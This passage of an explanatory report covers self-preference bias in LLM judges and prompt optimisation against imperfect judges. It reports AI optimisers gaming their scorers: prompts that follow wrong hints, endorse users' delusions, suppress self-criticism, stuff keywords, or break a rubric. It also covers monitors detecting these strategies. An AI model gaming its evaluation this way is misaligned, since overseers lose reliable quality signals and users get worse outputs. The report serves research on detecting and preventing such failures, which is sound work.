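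The excluded judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every quality. Such a judge can look biased without favouring itself. If it gives nearly everything a 6, it will overrate its own selections whenever they are weak, and the statistical model will count this as self-preference. This was a good reason to exclude these judges, but the result depended heavily on excluding them.

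Chae and colleagues also refitted the model with all ten judges, letting the bonus vary by judge. The average bonus stayed at 0.18 points, but the confidence interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44. The bonus varied so much (a standard deviation of 0.41) that about a third of similar judges would be expected to underrate their own selections. The refit showed no clear bias common to all the judges, but individual judges may still be biased in either direction. This supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that blind self-preference disappears.

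### The effect of "your own selection"

The second experiment added authorship labels. For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost equally in the blind test. The judge then scored every selection separately under each of two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so half the labels were false.

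The "own" label raised scores by 0.57 points for dimensionality, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for tellability and 0.29 for coherence. The true source made almost no difference. Under the "own" label, the judges' real selections averaged 4.92 and other models' selections averaged 4.91. The matching made that similarity likely, so it adds little to the evidence on blind self-preference. The evidence for the label's effect is much stronger, because the judges scored identical selections under both labels. Excluding the two weak judges raised the average effect slightly, from 0.43 to 0.47.

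All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under "another language model". Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised their scores under "own" and lowered them under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised them, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them. The directions of these changes are less certain than the gap between the labels, because the labelled prompt, unlike the blind one, also included the statement that the selector had considered the constraints most useful for a story.

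The researchers repeated the label test on research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Relative to the length of the scale, the overall effect was about a third as large as for the story selections. The drop in feasibility shows that the label doesn't make a judge more generous on every criterion.

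A prompt-improving loop can accidentally reveal authorship. If the retailer has a model write a summary and then grade it in the same conversation, the model can see from the history that the summary is its own. Grading in a new conversation removes that cue and takes almost no extra work.

### When the label is a model's name

In an earlier experiment, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, 2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts. The three models then voted for the best post on each topic and rated the posts' quality. They did this with no labels, with the real name of the model that wrote each post, and with false labels that also used real model names.

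The label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. Gemini gave its own posts 45% of its votes when they were unlabeled, 11% when they were labeled "Gemini" and 51% when they were labeled "Claude". Claude gave its own posts 47% of its votes when they were unlabeled, 60% when they were labeled "Claude" and 18% when they were labeled "Gemini". Quality ratings changed much less than votes, by at most 12 points out of 100.

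Real names make self-preference hard to isolate because a judge may also respond to a name's reputation. When true labels appeared, Claude's votes for its own posts rose by 13 points, but ChatGPT's votes for Claude's posts also rose by 11 points. Most of Claude's increase could therefore come from what models have learned about the name, and with only ten topics, the remaining two points could easily be chance. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by using "your own" and "another language model" instead of names.

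Newer models seem less sensitive to names. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), three models scored the writing quality of documents from 0 to 10 while only the filename changed, for instance to "Document_from_Claude". On four documents written by Popov, replacing a rival's brand name with the judge's own changed the average score only slightly: by −0.04 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, −0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and +0.05 for Gemini 4 Argon. Larger effects on individual documents partly cancelled out in these averages. With Claude as the judge, its own name lowered one document's score by 0.56 points and raised another's by 0.75.

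Popov then had the same three companies' models write 90 texts. When no author was named, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than the other judges' scores would predict, and Gemini scored its own family's 0.55 points higher. Claude scored its own family's 0.28 points lower. Labeling these texts with the judge's own name instead of a rival's raised scores by only 0.02 points for GPT and Claude and 0.16 for Gemini.

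For GPT and Gemini, the text mattered more than the name, whereas Chae and colleagues found a clear effect only from the label. Popov's texts contained the models' own writing, but the story selections did not. A filename is also a weaker cue than "your own selection", and a judge may not connect a brand name with itself.

### Does the judge know its own name?

Some models can't identify themselves unless they are told which model they are. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) discovered this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* when a very large self-preference effect disappeared. They gave each model a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war", and asked it to write either its own name or a rival model's after each word. An answer favoured the model if it paired the model's own name with a pleasant word or the rival's with an unpleasant one. A model with no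 preference would favour itself in about 50% of its answers.

| How the researchers reached GPT-4o | Answers favouring GPT over Gemini |
| --- | --- |
| Through the ChatGPT website | 98.4% |
| Through the API, with no identity given | 52.7% |
| Through the API, told that it was ChatGPT | 94.3% |
| Through the API, told that it was Gemini | 0.2% |

Developers' programs send requests to a model through an API (application programming interface). The website adds its own instructions, which apparently begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. A single line of this kind could restore or reverse the preference. When the researchers told a model that it was "Kingo", an invented name, the preference followed that name.

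Unlike grading, this test gives the model no output to assess, so it can't show whether a judge overrates its own work. The model must also choose one of two names for every word, so a slight but consistent leaning could produce a score near 100%.

Later experiments came closer to grading by having models rate job candidates and software products connected in some way to a particular model. When GPT-4o was assigned the ChatGPT identity, it gave a candidate who praised GPT an average of 5.17 out of 7 and a candidate who praised Gemini 4.98. When it was assigned the Gemini identity, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12. Ratings usually favored the candidate or product connected to the assigned identity, but many of the differences were under a quarter of a point, so the "extreme" in the paper's title describes the word test results better than these ratings.

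A loop that calls its judge through an API may therefore be less exposed to brand-name bias, as long as its instructions don't tell the judge which model it is. The phrase "your own" can still affect such a judge because it doesn't rely on a model name.

### Asking for fairness and disguising the style

Asking the judge to be fair is the easiest remedy, but it seems to do very little. When Lehr and colleagues told models to be "neutral and unbiased", the estimated rate at which their ratings favoured the option linked to their assigned identity fell only from 65.6% to 64.9%. In *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), reminding a judge about self-preference corrected none of its biased choices.

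Another remedy is to make it harder for a judge to recognise its own output. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with questions about long passages. Each model chose one of four options and explained its choice. A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms, and the judge compared its own answer with another model's, in both orders. The relevant cases are those in which the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

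The table shows how often four of the judges picked the right answer over their own wrong one.

| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The gains are real but small, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The edits don't seem to produce these gains by lowering quality. Human raters saw no difference between the original and edited explanations, and the edits had much less effect on a judge comparing two other models' answers.

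A judge can also lose accuracy if the edit makes it reject its own correct answers. Across all pairs with exactly one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three. The changes ranged from a gain of 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B to a loss of 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. Mahbub and Feng edited only the judge's own answers, so it is unclear what effect editing both answers would have, as a neutral procedure would require.

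They then disguised authorship more thoroughly by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Harmful self-preference nevertheless increased, probably because the judge could now compare only the content and chose the answer it agreed with.

Part of the original effect may not have been favouritism. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control for other models' mistakes to this kind of test, Llama 4 Scout supported its own mistakes more than other models', but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B supported their own less.

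### Panels and shared mistakes

A panel reduces the influence of any one judge. If one of three judges adds 0.3 points to its own outputs and the panel averages the scores, the bonus falls to 0.1. The retailer can remove this bonus by not letting a model grade its own outputs, although closely related models on the panel may still favour those outputs.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, argued early on for using panels of models as judges. They replaced GPT-4, then the usual judge, with three smaller models from different companies: GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Command R. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did. On the set with the largest gap, Cohen's kappa was 0.76 for the panel and 0.63 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo at the time.

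The panel was also fairer, because its errors varied less from model to model. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge reported for a range of models with the accuracy human graders reported. The difference had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. But GPT-4 was a weak baseline on these questions. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73, most of the way to the panel's score. The panel also barely improved on its best member, scoring 0.014 and 0.004 higher on two sets of questions and 0.006 lower on the third.

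Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, shows why larger panels help so little. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human answers for each item and calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. If *φ* were 0, nine judges would count as nine independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.39, so they counted as only about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would count as no more than about 2.6.

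The panel was right on 72.0% of these items, and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member was right on 84.2% and the panel on 77.7%. A panel can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best, since finding out requires human labels. These judges weren't grading their own outputs, so the result concerns shared mistakes, not self-preference. But it helps explain why, in the tests by Pombal and colleagues, a panel reduced GPT-5's large bias on programming tasks without removing it.

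### Changing the judge's internal state

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*, which carry information from one layer of the network to the next. *Activation steering* adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to push the model's behaviour in some direction. In one version, the vector is the difference between two averages:

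*v* = average activations in unbiased choices − average activations in biased choices

Barzdukas and colleagues used this method on Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. Three models from other families decided by majority which summary was better. Three of the four steering vectors reversed 97% of the choices in which Llama had wrongly preferred its own summary.

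The same three vectors also reversed between 47% and 93% of the choices in which Llama had correctly preferred its own summary. Suppose a judge picks its own summary 150 times, 100 times correctly and 50 times incorrectly. The vector with the 47% rate would fix about 48 of the incorrect choices but reverse 47 of the correct ones. It would also reverse half of the choices in which Llama had correctly picked GPT-3.5's summary. The vectors seem to have made Llama favour the other summary more often, without improving its ability to tell which was better.

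Fine-tuning Llama on examples of good and bad choices corrected only 49% of the biased choices, but it reversed far fewer correct ones (11% of those for its own summary and 8% of those for GPT-3.5's). The reversal figures may be unreliable, because the paper also reports that the simple reminder reversed every justified choice for Llama's own summary and corrected no unjustified ones, which is hard to believe.

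### Comparing one quality at a time

A judge that favors an output's style may also rate its other qualities more highly. To limit this, Yang and colleagues had judges pick the better of two responses separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The response that won on most of these qualities won overall.

They measured bias on pairs of responses that two other models had scored almost equally. For each judge, they calculated

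bias = rate of choosing its own response − rate of choosing a given response by another model

A choice counted only if the judge made it in both orders. The second rate comes from pairs in which the judge wrote neither response, and it corrects for judges that rarely make a consistent choice. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses and three showed almost no bias. The scores ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

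Yang and colleagues tried the remedy on four judges with high positive scores and report that it reduced bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three judges was much smaller, between 10% and 19% depending on how the paper calculated the overall average. The judges could still identify clearly better responses about as well as before. In the same test, asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly.

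The paper describes the original procedure in two ways, as a direct choice between two responses and as separate scores for each, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the qualities. The researchers also didn't test the method on judges that underrate their own work.

Scoring each quality separately doesn't stop authorship labels from influencing a judge. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, judges scored four qualities separately, and the label still changed all four scores.

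### What a user with API access can change

Most companies reach their judge through an API, so they can change its instructions and the text it reads but not its activations.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Possible through an API? | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove author labels and grade in a new conversation | The judge knows or believes that it wrote the output | Yes | Almost none |
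| Replace a few words | Familiar wording | Yes | One rewriting request per output |
| Use a panel without the output's author | One judge's own bias | Yes | One request per judge |
| Compare one quality at a time | A general impression that affects every quality | Yes | Longer instructions and replies |
| Steer activations | Internal patterns linked to biased choices | Usually not, because it needs access to the model's internals | Labelled examples and suitable hardware |

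The retailer should start by removing labels, since this takes almost no effort and strong evidence shows that labels affect scores. When the retailer compares models from different companies, the next most useful step is leaving the author off the panel. Replacing words is harder to justify for this task because the gains were modest and a careless synonym could change a fact in a complaint.

None of these remedies corrects a misreading that the writer and the judges share, so the retailer still needs the clerks to check some of the verdicts.

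## Optimising a prompt against an imperfect judge: theory and laboratory tests

A prompt-improving loop keeps the prompts with the highest scores, so it can keep a prompt either because its outputs are better or because they benefit from the judge's mistakes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes this problem mathematically. Two sets of laboratory experiments, one on repeated self-revision and one on deliberately flawed scoring, show parts of this problem in practice.

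### True quality and the proxy score

Wahi writes *R*(*x*, *y*) for the true quality of output *y* on input *x*, and *R̂*(*x*, *y*) for the judge's score. A prompt's true quality *J* and proxy score *Ĵ* are the averages over the inputs and the outputs it produces:

*J* = average of *R*(*x*, *y*)

*Ĵ* = average of *R̂*(*x*, *y*)

gap = *Ĵ* − *J*

No one can observe *J* directly, but the retailer could estimate it by asking the clerks to rate a sample of summaries. If the judge's average is 80 and the clerks' is 70 on the same scale, the gap is about 10 points.

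A large gap between *R̂* and *R* is harmless if the judge adds the same amount *c* to every output's score. Then *R̂* = *R* + *c*, so the judge still ranks all the outputs correctly, and the loop chooses the same prompt as it would with a perfect judge. An error that depends on the output can change the ranking. Suppose the judge gives ten extra points to any summary that describes the customer's mood. A prompt with an instruction to describe the mood will then score higher, even if the clerks have no use for that information.

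Wahi illustrates this with an invented model that can produce only five outputs.

| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Judge's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The judge is nearly right about the three common outputs but badly wrong about the two rare ones. Suppose a program draws several outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. With one draw, the average true quality is 0.31. With eight draws it rises to 0.68, because the program often finds output c. With more draws, the program finds the outputs that the judge overrates most, so the average true quality falls to 0.29 at 100 draws and to about 0.10 at 4,096, where the judge's average score is close to 1.

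Checking the judge beforehand could easily miss this weakness. Output e appears once in 200 draws, so a random sample of 50 has a 78% chance of containing no example of it (0.995⁵⁰). For the same reason, a judge can agree well with the clerks on ordinary summaries and still be unreliable on those an optimised prompt produces.

More searching can also lower true quality from the start, with no initial rise. This happens in a second version of the example, where the judge gives a score of 0.90 to output a, the most common and worst output.

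### Why a short edit can matter

Limiting how much the optimiser may change a prompt is a weaker precaution than it seems, because the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. The target model applies the prompt to every input, so one sentence telling it to write for someone who hasn't read the complaint could change every summary, while three paragraphs urging accuracy might change almost none. In an experiment described below, deleting one instruction from the user's message raised the average proxy score from 0.69 to 0.87.

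A limit on how much the *outputs* change does give some protection. Wahi measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*d* = average over inputs of Σ *q*(*y*) log( *q*(*y*) / *q*₀(*y*) )

where *q*₀(*y*) and *q*(*y*) are the probabilities of output *y* under the old and new prompts. If *M* is the difference between the judge's largest and smallest errors, then

| new gap − old gap | ≤ *M* √(*d*/2)

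The square-root term limits how much probability can move between outputs, and *M* limits how much each unit of moved probability can change the average error. With scores between 0 and 1, *M* is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 can change the gap by at most 0.2. Limiting the number of edited words does not guarantee such a bound. A company that uses its model through an API may be unable to calculate *d*.

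The bound also doesn't determine which of two changes is worse. In another of Wahi's examples, a model produces three equally bad outputs with equal probability, and the judge overrates only the second. One change makes the first output much more common (*d* = 0.280) and reduces the gap from 0.33 to 0.15. A much smaller change makes the second output more common (*d* = 0.013) and raises the gap from 0.33 to 0.40.

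### When self-preference cancels out

Wahi doesn't apply this analysis to self-preference, but it extends easily. The example below is an inference from the framework with invented scores, and no experiment has tested it directly. Suppose prompt A produces summaries worth 70 points and prompt B produces summaries worth 68.

| Situation | Prompt A | Prompt B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect judge | 70 | 68 | A |
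| The judge's own model runs both prompts, with an equal bonus | 70 + 5 = 75 | 68 + 5 = 73 | A |
| The judge's own model runs both, but B's summaries are closer to its usual style | 70 + 5 = 75 | 68 + 8 = 76 | B |
| The judge's own model runs only B | 70 | 68 + 5 = 73 | B |

If the judge gives two prompts the same bonus, it cancels out when they are compared. The worse prompt wins only if its bonus exceeds the better prompt's by more than the true difference in quality. This can happen more easily later in the search, when the remaining candidates may differ little in quality. A large pool of candidates is also more likely to contain one whose outputs happen to suit the judge.

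Some evidence suggests that the bonus varies. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on programming tasks was much stronger for long outputs and for those the judge recognised as its own. A prompt that makes a model write longer programs could therefore increase the bonus. But the researchers compared outputs from different models, not from one model under different prompts, so the size of this effect in a prompt-optimisation loop is unknown.

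Judges may not always reward writing like their own, either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested versions of two model families saved at successive stages of training. Later training made the models' stories more predictable, but barely increased their preference for predictable stories when they judged the other family's work. The increase was at most about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. This evidence is weak, because the test used only ten story prompts and every trained judge failed a basic competence check. One judge preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time.

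### Prompts that the judge wrote itself

A judge's preference for its own prompts is different from a preference for its own outputs. In most loops the judge reads only the outputs, so it can prefer its own prompts only indirectly, if they lead the target model to write in a way the judge favours. A model that reviews the text of competing prompts could also favour its own directly. No published experiment appears to isolate either effect.

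The circularity check that Wu and colleagues ran on PDO comes fairly close, but it compared two optimisation methods, not prompts by different authors.

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what happens when one model does everything. It optimised prompts for answering questions from Swiss law exams. Each of the four models that answered the questions also revised its own prompt, using a textual-gradient method. Either Qwen3-32B or DeepSeek-V3 supplied the scores and feedback during the six-round search, and both then scored the final prompt's answers to 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gains over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

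| Target model and optimiser | Qwen guided the search: Qwen's score, DeepSeek's score | DeepSeek guided the search: DeepSeek's score, Qwen's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-oss-20B | +5.45, +7.17 | +3.40, +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20, +3.50 | +2.79, +1.00 |
| GPT-oss-120B | +6.51, +3.92 | +4.72, +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.74, +12.06 | +5.97, +5.77 |

In one condition, Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts, ran them and judged the answers. The gain was 4.20 points by Qwen's scores and 3.50 by those of DeepSeek, which was not used in the search, so most of the gain doesn't depend on Qwen's own preferences. The gain was also the smallest that Qwen measured for any of the four target models, so there is no sign that it especially favoured its own prompts. Still, each result comes from a single search, the two judges may share preferences, and lawyers did no new grading.

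The choice of judge did affect the prompts. For three of the four target models, even DeepSeek gave higher scores to the prompts developed with Qwen's feedback than to those developed with its own. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek's strictness. Its feedback added prohibitions and details from particular cases to the prompts, while Qwen's more lenient feedback added general advice on how to structure an answer. With only two judges, it's hard to know whether strictness or another difference between them was responsible.

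A direct test of prompt self-preference would have two models each write prompts for the same task and a third model run all of them. The first two models would then judge the outputs without seeing the prompts, and people would rate the same outputs. A judge shows self-preference if it favours the outputs of its own prompts more than the human ratings justify.

The third model matters because a prompt can work better on the model it was written for. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimised prompts for 11 models on a test of logical inference and tried each prompt on the other ten. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, so most prompts helped the other models little or not at all. If each author model also ran its own prompts, a fair judge might prefer them because they produced better answers.

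### A model that grades its own revisions

The clearest early evidence that a model's self-assessment can get worse in a loop comes from experiments on outputs rather than prompts. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied *self-refinement*, in which one model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, keeping the revision only if it scores higher than the previous version by the model's own assessment. They tested six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini, on translation, writing with required words, and mathematics, for up to ten rounds.

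For translation, a perfect text scored 0, each minor error cost one point and each major error cost five, down to a minimum of −25. The researchers defined a model's bias as

bias = average of (model's score for its own output − true quality)

They usually estimated true quality with an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference translation. As a check, one graduate student graded samples of 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from before the first revision and after the tenth.

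| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |

The student's grades showed no measurable improvement, so the bias grew because the models gave themselves higher scores. In one example, GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0 after two revisions, while the human score was −11 before and after. The revised texts did score higher on an automatic measure of fluency and ease of understanding, but a fluent translation can still have the wrong meaning.

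This bias isn't quite self-preference as defined earlier, because a model that overrates every translation equally would also have a high bias. The bias could grow even without favouritism. If the judge's errors are random, a loop that keeps only higher-scoring revisions will tend to keep those the judge overrated. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern without any revision. When Llama 2 7B picked the best of its own translations, its bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

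Another test gives more direct evidence about style. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini paraphrased 100 translations from a separate system, with instructions to use their own style and not try to improve the text. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. The paraphrases were worse by the automatic measure, but all three models rated them as improvements. This is the best available evidence that a judge favours a text more as it gets closer to the judge's own style, although the test changed the wording of the translations rather than a prompt.

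Outside feedback worked much better. The researchers replaced the model's self-criticism with feedback from a separate evaluator that had access to the reference translation. The evaluator identified each error's location, type and severity, but didn't supply the correction. Over five rounds, all three models' translations improved, and the bias was much lower than with self-feedback. For the translation that GPT-4 had failed to improve alone, the human score rose from −11 to −1.

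The evaluator had access to a correct answer, so the result doesn't show that feedback from any second model would help. The models are also several generations old, and size made a difference even among them. Llama 2 70B's bias levelled off after the fifth round, while the two smaller versions' bias kept growing. A current model may make fewer mistakes about its own work, but a loop that accepts revisions based on those judgments still selects for the remaining mistakes.

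### Exploits that a person can read

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll tested what a prompt optimiser does with a deliberately wrong scoring rule. They used GEPA, which revises a prompt after reading the outputs and their scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B ran the prompts, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the revisions.

Each of the three tasks had a known flaw in its scoring:

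- **Exam questions.** Half of the questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the score rewarded that answer.
- **False beliefs.** Users asked about unfounded ideas. The score rewarded agreement if the user seemed to trust AI, and a sensible reply otherwise.
- **Word puzzles.** The model had to solve a puzzle and then list possible faults in its solution. The grading model read this list, so admitting a fault could lower the score.

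The researchers also measured true quality, for instance by always rewarding the correct exam answer. The table shows the prompts with the highest proxy scores. The last column covers only cases where the flaw could be exploited.

| Task | Proxy score | True score | Outputs that exploited the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam questions (six kinds of hint) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
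| False beliefs | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word puzzles | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These prompts usually contained the strategy as explicit instructions, such as to follow any hint or to express no doubt about the solution. The researchers were therefore able to remove it by having another model delete the instructions that encouraged the known exploit and leave the rest. Across the three tasks, proxy scores fell, true scores rose and exploitation became less common. On the word puzzles, the true score rose from 0.392 to 0.492 and the rate of exploitation fell from 47.0% to 24.7%. The size of that improvement is uncertain because it comes from nine runs that varied considerably.

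Deletion worked less well when the editing model was given only a general instruction to remove strategies that took advantage of flawed scoring, without being told what the exploit was. The true score on the word puzzles reached just 0.412, and the exploitation rate was still 43.4%. The editing model didn't identify instructions to omit criticism as a problem because it hadn't been told that users had asked for criticism. Reviewing a prompt can thus require the same explicit criteria as grading its outputs, although on the other two tasks the general instruction worked about as well as the specific one.

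These experiments also made exploitation more likely than it would be in ordinary use. In the deletion runs, the researchers told the optimiser to look for ways to exploit the score, because the models seemed reluctant to suggest them. Without that instruction, GEPA still found the exploit readily on the exam questions but much less often on the other two tasks. On each of those two, only one run without the instruction produced prompts that exploited the flaw more than 60% of the time.

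That run's prompts for the word puzzles were also harder to read. A monitoring model found the strategy stated in the prompt for 32% of the exploiting outputs, compared with 93% for equally exploitative prompts from runs that had asked for exploits. Both rates were far higher than the 1% it found in the written reasoning of models that had learned the exploit through reinforcement learning.

Some prompts encouraged an exploit without describing it. On the false-belief task, an instruction to use certain technical terms led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Most such cases appeared after the editing model deleted the main instruction but left a related one. A person might notice that the remaining instruction looked odd, but would have to run the prompt to learn what it did.

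### New cases and new judges

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an optimiser scored by a model judge wrote a memorised answer key into the prompt. The researchers tested the prompt on held-out topics, where the key was little help, so it didn't inflate the final result. The held-out test didn't stop the optimiser from writing the key.

Testing a prompt on new cases can't reveal that it exploits the judge if the same judge scores them, because it will make the same mistake again. Wahi therefore distinguishes independent inputs from independent evaluators and recommends stating which a test provides. A second judge can expose the first judge's mistakes only if it doesn't share them.

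The retailer's best final test is to have the clerks rate summaries of new complaints. If the judge's average score has risen from 70 to 80 during the search but the clerks rate the old and new prompts' summaries equally, the loop has raised the score without finding a better prompt. The retailer should use the clerks' ratings for this test only once or twice. If it keeps using the same ratings to decide which prompt to keep or when to stop, they become part of what the loop optimises.

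## Reports from prompt optimisation in production

Biddulph and Carroll chose the flaws in their scoring, but a company that runs a prompt-optimisation loop on its own work has to discover the flaws in its own scoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops on ten sets of test cases. Two sets covered commercial contracts, seven covered compliance with company policies, and one covered code quality. Each set had between 9 and 100 cases, and every model in the loops came from the same family.

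### Who can change the prompt

Wahi divided the work so that no part of the loop could both propose a change and apply it:

- **The critic** reads the prompt and the failed cases and diagnoses the problem, but may not suggest new wording.
- **The optimiser** drafts a small edit based on the diagnosis. It can't run tests or change the prompt itself.
- **The teacher** reviews the text of the edit, for instance to see whether it states a general rule or just memorises one case.
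- **The orchestrator** runs the tests and applies accepted edits. It is the only part with access to files and tools.

Before the teacher sees an edit, the orchestrator applies fixed rules. The edit may add at most one example and normally change at most two instructions. It may not tell the target model to read files or run commands, and it must leave the required output format unchanged. An edit *p* enters the prompt *S* only if

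*M*(*p*) = 1 and *T*(*p*) = 1

and it stays there only if

*R*(*S* with *p*) ≥ *R*(*S*)

Here *M* is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check, *T* is 1 if the teacher approves it, and *R* is the pass rate on the training cases. An edit that fails a mechanical check is rejected even if the teacher approves it. The optimiser has up to three attempts to fix a rejected edit. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for hospital discharge summaries, where a rewritten prompt must pass four fixed checks on its output format.

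The teacher's approval did not reliably predict performance. Over about fifty rounds, six approved edits lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the orchestrator reversed them. The acceptance rule stops a model from approving a badly formed edit, but the final test is still only as reliable as the scores behind *R*, which came from a model judge in the contract suites.

### How a worse prompt got a better score

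In an early prototype, the loop was revising the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One revision replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the scoring program gave each one a default score of 3. The average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the broken prompt.

A fixed default score can have a lower average error than a real judge when the judge is too generous. Suppose experts rate three programs 2, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 4, 4 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.33 points, while answering 3 every time gives an average error of 0.67. Wahi says that only a human audit caught the problem, although the paper's table of automatic rejections also includes it.

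Looking at the scores would have helped. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) recommend checking a judge's output for missing or constant scores before using it. They tried their procedure on a training coach for dental hygiene students, not in production, but the same check would detect a column containing only 3s in any setting.

Another failure began with a wrong label. A program that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked contracts as compliant if it did not find a particular piece of text, including an agreement that lacked required tax clauses. The target model correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score by making the prompt worse at the task.

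In a third case, the optimiser found that a judge scored written explanations higher when they contained certain keywords, so it instructed the target model to begin each explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but Wahi reports no gain in how precisely the model identified defects.

The size of that jump is uncertain. The reasoning scores appear to come from the compliance suites, none of which had more than 19 cases. At that size, 23.1% must be 3 of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15. The two rates therefore seem to be based on different numbers of cases, and part of the rise may come from a change in which cases were counted.

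Some early scores were also too high because the setup left the reference answers accessible to the models being tested.

These are one author's reports about internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. They are still useful, because a single failure shows that such a failure is possible, and Wahi explains each mechanism in enough detail for other developers to look for it. The reports don't show how common these failures are. On the largest suite, with 100 cases, none of the safeguards had to intervene.

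### Six rounds of calibrating a judge

Wahi also tried to make the code-quality judge agree better with the reference ratings. The judge was too lenient. For example, it gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released the memory it used, while an expert gave the service 1. Wahi changed the rubric and instructions over four rounds to try to correct such errors. In the sixth round, Wahi left the rubric alone and required the judge to write its rationale before its score.

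The table gives the share of 54 code repositories on which the judge matched the reference score exactly. The counts follow from the percentages.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% (25) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
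| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in frontend code | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

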